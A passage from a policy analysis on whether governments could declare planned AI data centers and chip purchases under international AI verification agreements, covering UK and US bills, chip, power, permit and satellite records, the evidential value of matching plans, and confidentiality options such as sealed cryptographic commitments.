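The Loughton entry is the kind supporters of forward declarations hope for. At 2 kilowatts each, 23,040 chips would need 46 megawatts, which is within the site's initial 50 megawatts. If the site grew to 90 megawatts, it could power about 22,000 more chips than the entry mentions, and the verifier could ask when the owner meant to install them. If a satellite image from mid-2027 showed an empty plot, the verifier would have reason to ask for a new date.

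Nscale, a British data-center company, and its partners announced those figures in September 2025. The British government supplied none of them, and no law required the announcement. The two entries with more government involvement are vaguer. At Culham, the government had land and an ambition but had published no list of equipment. At Edinburgh, it had promised money for a machine but hadn't publicly settled the details.

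Chip makers release new models every year or two, so a developer planning a building for 2029 may sensibly wait until 2028 to choose its chips. The blanks therefore aren't evidence of concealment. Developers required to name a chip type four years ahead would have to guess. A better rule would require the site and megawatts at the first approval, and the chips once someone has ordered them.

Britain could fill some of these fields from records that already exist, but for others it would need new powers:

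| Field | Public supercomputers | Private data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Site and owner | Existing contracts | Existing planning applications, held by local councils |
| Megawatts | Existing contracts | Existing connection agreements, held by network companies |
| Opening date | Existing contracts | Partly, from the agreed connection date; new power needed for the company's own schedule |
| Chip type and number | Existing contracts, once signed | New power needed |
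| Training or other use | Existing funding terms | New power needed |

Even the existing records would take work to assemble. England alone has hundreds of planning authorities, and a developer may apply to one through a subsidiary set up for the project. The connection agreements may contain commercial terms that a network company can't simply hand to a ministry. Officials would need to match each site's planning application with its connection agreement, or risk declaring the same site twice.

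The German argument from 1996 applies most strongly to the last two rows. Councils and network companies regulate data centers as safety inspectors regulated laboratories, and this gives them no general right to ask which chips a company will buy or what it will train on them. The argument is weaker for a site's location and size than it was for nuclear research, because nobody can run 50,000 AI chips in a university basement, where a small team could work on enrichment without a special permit.

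Governments can pass laws that require private data centers to report to them, as Germany has done. Its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires those above 300 kilowatts to report to a federal register every year. EU rules set a similar duty from 500 kilowatts, with an annual deadline of 15 May. These reports give energy use and installed power at existing sites. They don't cover future chips, but a legislature could also require operators to report the chips they have ordered.

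Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would put most data centers above 1 megawatt under supervision to protect them from attacks. A regulator with a list of the country's data centers would be well placed to compile a declaration, though it would still need authority to ask about sites that haven't been built yet.

### Whether current proposals would collect plans

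Most of the AI measures that Washington considered in 2026 deal with models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, contains no known duty to declare future computing capacity. Its commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). An auditor checking a company's controls might come across its construction plans, but would have no duty to pass them to the government.

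The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) begin too late to give notice of construction. The July 2026 text defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The main duties apply to developers that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. All of these tests depend on what a company has already done. A newcomer could order 200,000 chips and remain outside the definition until it began its first large training run, and a company that only rents out its data centers might never meet it.

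The bill would also let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from growing regulation, but a verifier would need lower thresholds if developers need less computing each year to reach the same capability. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the sponsors' requirements, which include model cards, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, but not plans for new data centers. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

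Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a full licensing regime in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but they describe no requirement to declare planned compute. A license application can't replace advance notice, because a company has already built the data center and finished the training by the time it asks to release a model.

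The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, comes closer. Its sponsors emphasise safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and none of these needs a forecast of capacity. But Hashim and colleagues found that the draft would also give CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, a stronger power to make companies specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow "or on inputs to the development of frontier models".

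Compute is the most obvious such input. If CAISI used the power that way, a company might have to declare that it would use no more than 300 megawatts for training in 2029, and then keep to that limit. This would resemble Iran's enrichment plan more than the ten-year clause, because the company would be promising a specific future figure. But the power is optional, most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and CAISI could choose to limit capabilities instead. The company would also make its declaration to its own government, which would have to decide whether to share it abroad.

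The clearest duty to report information about the future is in a bill that has little to do with AI safety. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, covers the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026. Owners of new data centers of 25 megawatts or more would have to file estimates of their electricity and water use, backup power and distance from neighbouring property at least 180 days before opening.

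Twenty-five megawatts can power 12,500 AI chips, so the threshold would cover sites well below the size of the largest clusters. The bill would also remove some of the obstacles that worried Germany. It would override confidentiality clauses that prevent disclosure, and a company that negligently failed to report could owe up to $50,000 a day, or $4.5 million for a three-month delay. The maximum fine under the American reporting proposal of 2024 was $10,000.

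The required information doesn't include chips. It covers all large data centers, whether or not they run AI, so a verifier would still have to identify the ones that do. That is difficult even with a definition like the one in another part of the same bill. For tax purposes, the bill defines an AI data center as one with at least one graphics processor and at least 20 percent of the facility in use for AI, but King & Spalding note that it doesn't explain how to calculate the 20 percent. If the figure refers to power, a 100-megawatt site could hold anywhere from 10,000 to 50,000 AI chips and meet the definition.

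The bill also names no federal regulator to collect the penalties in states that decline to enforce it. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends, though its ideas may return in 2027. In the House, Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer have proposed requiring AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Those reports would cover environmental footprints, so they would be most useful for checking earlier forecasts.

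Politicians have thus found it easier to ask about future electricity and water use than about future AI. Voters worry about their household bills, and utilities can't plan without the figures. An international verifier could use the annual reports without any treaty, because Warner's bill would have federal agencies publish them. If the government repeated the reports in a declaration, it would add little except taking responsibility for their accuracy.

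Britain's international proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office listed the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not planned compute. Negotiators could try to include planned compute under the disclosure of risks, but a government can easily argue that an unfinished building is neither a risk nor an incident.

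Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. If the compact included declarations by site, Britain could not at first complete its own form, because it has no general power to make companies reveal which chips they plan to install. The Secretariat's 1996 answer, that a state accepting the duty has to change its law to meet it, would apply to Britain too.

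## What a compute plan would add to chip, power and satellite records

If Britain changed its law and sent a verifier a complete list of planned data centers, the list would include many that the verifier could already find in planning files, chip sales and satellite images. The list would add only what those records leave out, and the state would have to disclose information it had not made public. A plan adds fairly little in a country with open records. It adds the most where governments publish the least, but those governments may also be the most reluctant to disclose their plans.

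### What AI verification proposals ask states to declare

Researchers have proposed detailed schemes for verifying AI agreements, most of which start from chips that already exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which organisations would have to declare the large clusters they own and what they do with them. A verifier would check that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could be secret work on a cluster the verifier knows about, or any work on an undeclared cluster. The framework does not require organisations to declare clusters they intend to build.

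Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and suppliers' records as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. Another supplement, which comes from the IAEA, would have inspectors visit a data center during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Inspectors would need some advance notice of the construction, but this would be closer to the nuclear rules on design information than to a ten-year plan.

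In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect states to use satellites and intelligence work to learn the broad outlines of each other's compute and power investments without any cooperation. In their summary, they say this monitoring is important for limiting what a state can leave out of its declarations, but they don't mention a duty to declare planned sites. If they are right about how much states can observe, rivals already know roughly what a general plan would contain.

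The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* proposes that developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check the notice before granting access. This notice could come years after the data center was built.

One draft treaty follows the same pattern. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Each state would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. States would also report training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations before the runs begin, and ban larger ones. The articles on training, existing chips and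 chip production don't require states to declare planned data centers. The verifier might therefore first receive formal notice of a new site two weeks before chips are moved there.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar regime led by the United States and China. Its members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how operators use them.

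*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals into categories and has no category for declaring planned sites. The categories are broad, so the paper could have left out a minor provision in one proposal. But the gap also makes sense if a verifier tracks every new chip from the factory to the data center where it is installed, because no new chip can then reach a building the verifier doesn't know about. A list of future buildings would be nearly redundant for detecting violations, though it could still help with hiring inspectors. Plans matter more if chip tracking is incomplete or starts after a state has accumulated a large stock of chips.

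### How early each record reveals a new site

Chip sales give the least warning. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for cataloguing AI data centers assumes that chips are first used about three months after they are sold. Sales records are also better for identifying chips' owners than their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten, using earlier Epoch AI figures, report that researchers had traced 78 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (15.7 million) to a company, but only 15 percent to specific buildings.

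Coverage has improved since. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its catalogue included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The earlier percentage was a share of chips rather than of computing capacity, so the two aren't directly comparable. The remaining capacity isn't necessarily secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the biggest sites, and data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of it.

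Power records can start much earlier, because a developer has to request a large connection well before using it, although many requests in Texas never result in one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from Memphis, where xAI built its Colossus data center. In July 2024 the local utility published an annotated image marking the site of a future 150-megawatt substation. By May 2025 the substation was supplying 142 megawatts.

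Grid records help less when a data center has its own power station. Colossus 2, xAI's next site, had roughly 770,000 chips and needed nearly 1 gigawatt in July 2026. It draws power from a dedicated gas plant about 1.5 kilometres away, across the state line in Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) shows that a NASA satellite could measure the plant's pollution as its output rose. Such measurements are useful confirmation, but are available only after the turbines have started.

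Building and environmental permits contain the most detail about the future. An American developer normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Generator capacity gives a rough idea of the site's power demand, though the largest sites increasingly have much less backup than they need at full load. Local governments differ in what they put online, and permits are a weaker source in many other countries. Permits also go out of date. Microsoft paused the second phase of a Wisconsin data center in January 2025, and an analyst relying only on the permits would have expected that phase too soon.

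Satellite images show a site as soon as builders clear the land. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), the sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest at under two years. Analysts can count cooling units to estimate the power of the computers inside, and Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that is a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts.

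| Record | First sign of a new site | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | About three months before use | The site's location |
| Power connections | Often before construction | Sites with their own power; whether anyone will build |
| Permits | Usually before construction | Later changes; sites in places that don't publish permits |
| Satellite images | Land clearing, typically one to 3.6 years before operation | Owner, user, chip type and later phases |

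Epoch AI can follow most of the sites it covers two to three years ahead by combining these records. Declared compute figures are useful only about that far ahead too, so an analyst might learn little new about the location, size or timing of a large American site from a government's declaration.

Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out*, an online visualisation of Epoch AI's data, are Chinese. China certainly has more AI data centers than that, and Globaia attributes the low count to the limits of open sources. National intelligence agencies presumably know of many others, but an international verifier would depend on what those agencies chose to share. A Chinese government list of sites with their locations and megawatts could be the best single record available to the verifier.

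### Knowing where to look

Satellites work much better when an analyst already has a location. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, through images from 2024 and 2025. On 3 May 2024, the site had two fenced construction yards and some storage units. The developer, Khazna, did not announce the project until 15 October. An analyst could have seen early construction in the May image, but nothing that identified it as a data center. The federation concludes that images are good for tracking construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* adds that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

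Once Khazna had named the place, anyone could check progress there. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", so a declaration would need to define stages of construction as well as give a location.

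Memphis is a better test of whether overhead images can check permitted numbers. The federation reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After local complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12, and by then the authorities had approved 15 as permanent. At Colossus 2, the satellite study of air pollution found emissions far above the level expected from the permit.

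In both places, the observation was meaningful because outsiders could compare a physical site with a limit written in a specific document, and they found a large difference. These cases don't show that states would respond the same way, because they concern pollution at one company's sites, and local authorities already had power over those sites.

A declaration must also arrive early enough to direct the search. The IAEA's timetable can allow more than sixteen months between approval and declaration, and by then builders may have cleared the land, which satellites can see. To give earlier warning than satellites, a compute agreement would have to require notice before construction begins.

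### What a match or a mismatch is worth

The value of a compute plan depends on how differently honest and dishonest states behave. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state is hiding compute. If the state then files a vague plan, as 90 percent of honest states and 85 percent of states hiding compute would, the estimate falls only to about 9.5 percent.

Now suppose the plan is specific enough to compare with chip, power and satellite records. It matches them for 80 percent of honest states and 30 percent of hiding ones. In a group of 1,000 such states, the results would be:

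| | Honest states | Hiding states | Chance that a state with this result is hiding compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan matches the records | 720 | 30 | 4 percent |
| Plan doesn't match | 180 | 70 | 28 percent |

A mismatch nearly triples the verifier's estimate of the probability that a state is dishonest, but 180 of the 250 states with a mismatch are still honest. A mismatch would therefore justify a letter or a request to visit, but would be a poor basis for sanctions.

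Adding a second, independent record with the same odds would lower the estimate to about 1.5 percent if both records matched and raise it to 58 percent if neither did. But real records overlap. A delayed building will have both an empty plot and an unused power connection, so counting these as separate evidence would exaggerate the suspicion.

The 30 percent is the least certain of the invented figures. A hiding state can declare all its open sites accurately and leave out one. Its plan will match the records unless they contain chips or power that the declared sites can't account for. If such a state's plan matched 70 percent of the time, a match would lower the estimate only to 8.9 percent and a mismatch would raise it to 14 percent. A specific plan is therefore only as good as the records used to check it. Those records get weaker as sites get smaller, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect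 that as dangerous AI needs less compute, the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of verification to fail.

Ordinary delays would blunt the test too, so the verifier should count as mismatches only chips, power or buildings beyond what the state declared.

A register of existing clusters would allow much the same comparison for every site already in operation. A plan would also cover sites under construction, so the verifier could ask questions before anyone trains a model there.

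### What rivals could learn

Information that reassures a verifier can also help an adversary. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check a declared run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work itself. These could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work.

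A plan for future sites would reveal some of this sooner. If a government declares that a 500-megawatt site will open in 2029 once its gas turbines arrive, a rival learns that turbines are holding it up and might try to buy them first. A site next to an air base suggests a military customer. A landowner who knows that a developer needs the next field can raise the price, and a competitor can estimate when the developer will be ready to train a larger model.

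How much secrecy the state gives up depends on what it declares. Foreign satellites can find a site once builders clear the land, so a state that declares the site's location and size shortly beforehand loses at most a short period of secrecy. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns compute less sensitive than declarations of how the owners use it, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Satellites can't show chip types, customers or intended uses, which are the details a verifier most needs from the state and the state has most reason to protect.

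Rivals might also respond to a plan by building more. Suppose one country intends to build 5 gigawatts, and its rival expects it to build 4 and plans to build the same amount. An honest declaration would give the rival a reason to add another gigawatt. But if the rival had expected 8, the same declaration would let it cut its plans by 3. Disclosure can therefore slow a race when each side overestimates the other. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 helped show that it had very few.

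No study appears to have measured which effect is more common for compute. Daley's argument suggests the answer depends partly on what the leader expects to win. If neither side thinks a small lead will last, both may value advance warning, but a country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to tell its rival how to catch up.

### Confidential filing, totals and sealed lists

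The simplest reply is to keep the plans confidential, as the IAEA does. Under the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, the agency would keep declared training runs secret unless it found a violation, and a similar rule could cover sites. The record of keeping nuclear plans confidential is fairly good, but two detailed plans did become public, Iran's through a leak and the American draft through a printing office's mistake. Secrecy would also have to last. Daley warns that a state must consider what a rival could infer from stored data both now and with future AI systems.

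The UN board notes that even basic information about location or computing capacity could give away strategic secrets, so a state might prefer to declare one national total instead of a list of sites. A single total would make the check much weaker. If a state declares 2 gigawatts and has openly built 1.4, six unlisted sites of 100 megawatts each would fit within the total. If the state had declared a list of sites, finding even one of the six would be a reason to question the declaration. Regional totals would be a compromise, at least in countries large enough for a region to contain several sites.

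A third option is to use cryptographic commitments, which Harack and colleagues recommend for checking computations. A commitment is a short string of characters, calculated from a document, that fixes the document's contents without revealing them. A government could write a separate entry for each planned site, add a long random number to each so that nobody could guess the contents, and give the verifier only the resulting strings. If satellite images later showed an unfamiliar building, the government would hand over the matching entry and its random number. The verifier would repeat the calculation, and if the result matched a string it already held, the government must have written that entry before the building was found.

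Sealed entries would protect sites that nobody had asked about, and they fit Daley's advice to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else a monitor might learn. But the verifier couldn't use them to hire inspectors or decide where to point a satellite. A government could also file hundreds of entries for places where it might want to build. The agreement would need to limit the number of entries and make the government open each one after a few years, so that the verifier could see how many had been real plans.

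### Who would read the plan

A state might be willing to disclose its compute plan to an international verifier but not to its rivals, who often have the best means of checking it. Baker and colleagues write that states may more readily trust a third party to act in good faith, but that it would lack the major powers' intelligence capabilities. Governments could help by sending the verifier their images and tips, which it would compare with the confidential plans without showing the plans to anyone. The IAEA already receives information from governments in this way.

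In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties. The published findings don't cover declarations of future plans, so they are better evidence on who might check a compute plan than on whether states would supply one.

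If the first agreement on AI compute were between only the United States and China, and they followed the usual precedent, each would give its plan directly to the other. Keeping the plans confidential from outsiders would then do little to reassure either side. The two could instead create a joint body to hold the plans, but pairs of rivals have not normally done this.

The survey also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties themselves. These tools suit a working data center better than a planned one, which has no equipment to monitor yet. For sites under construction, the main tool would be satellites. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with another state's satellites and similar monitoring are in two-country treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. The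 If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft would put both rules into a treaty open to every country, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues' data suggest would be a first.
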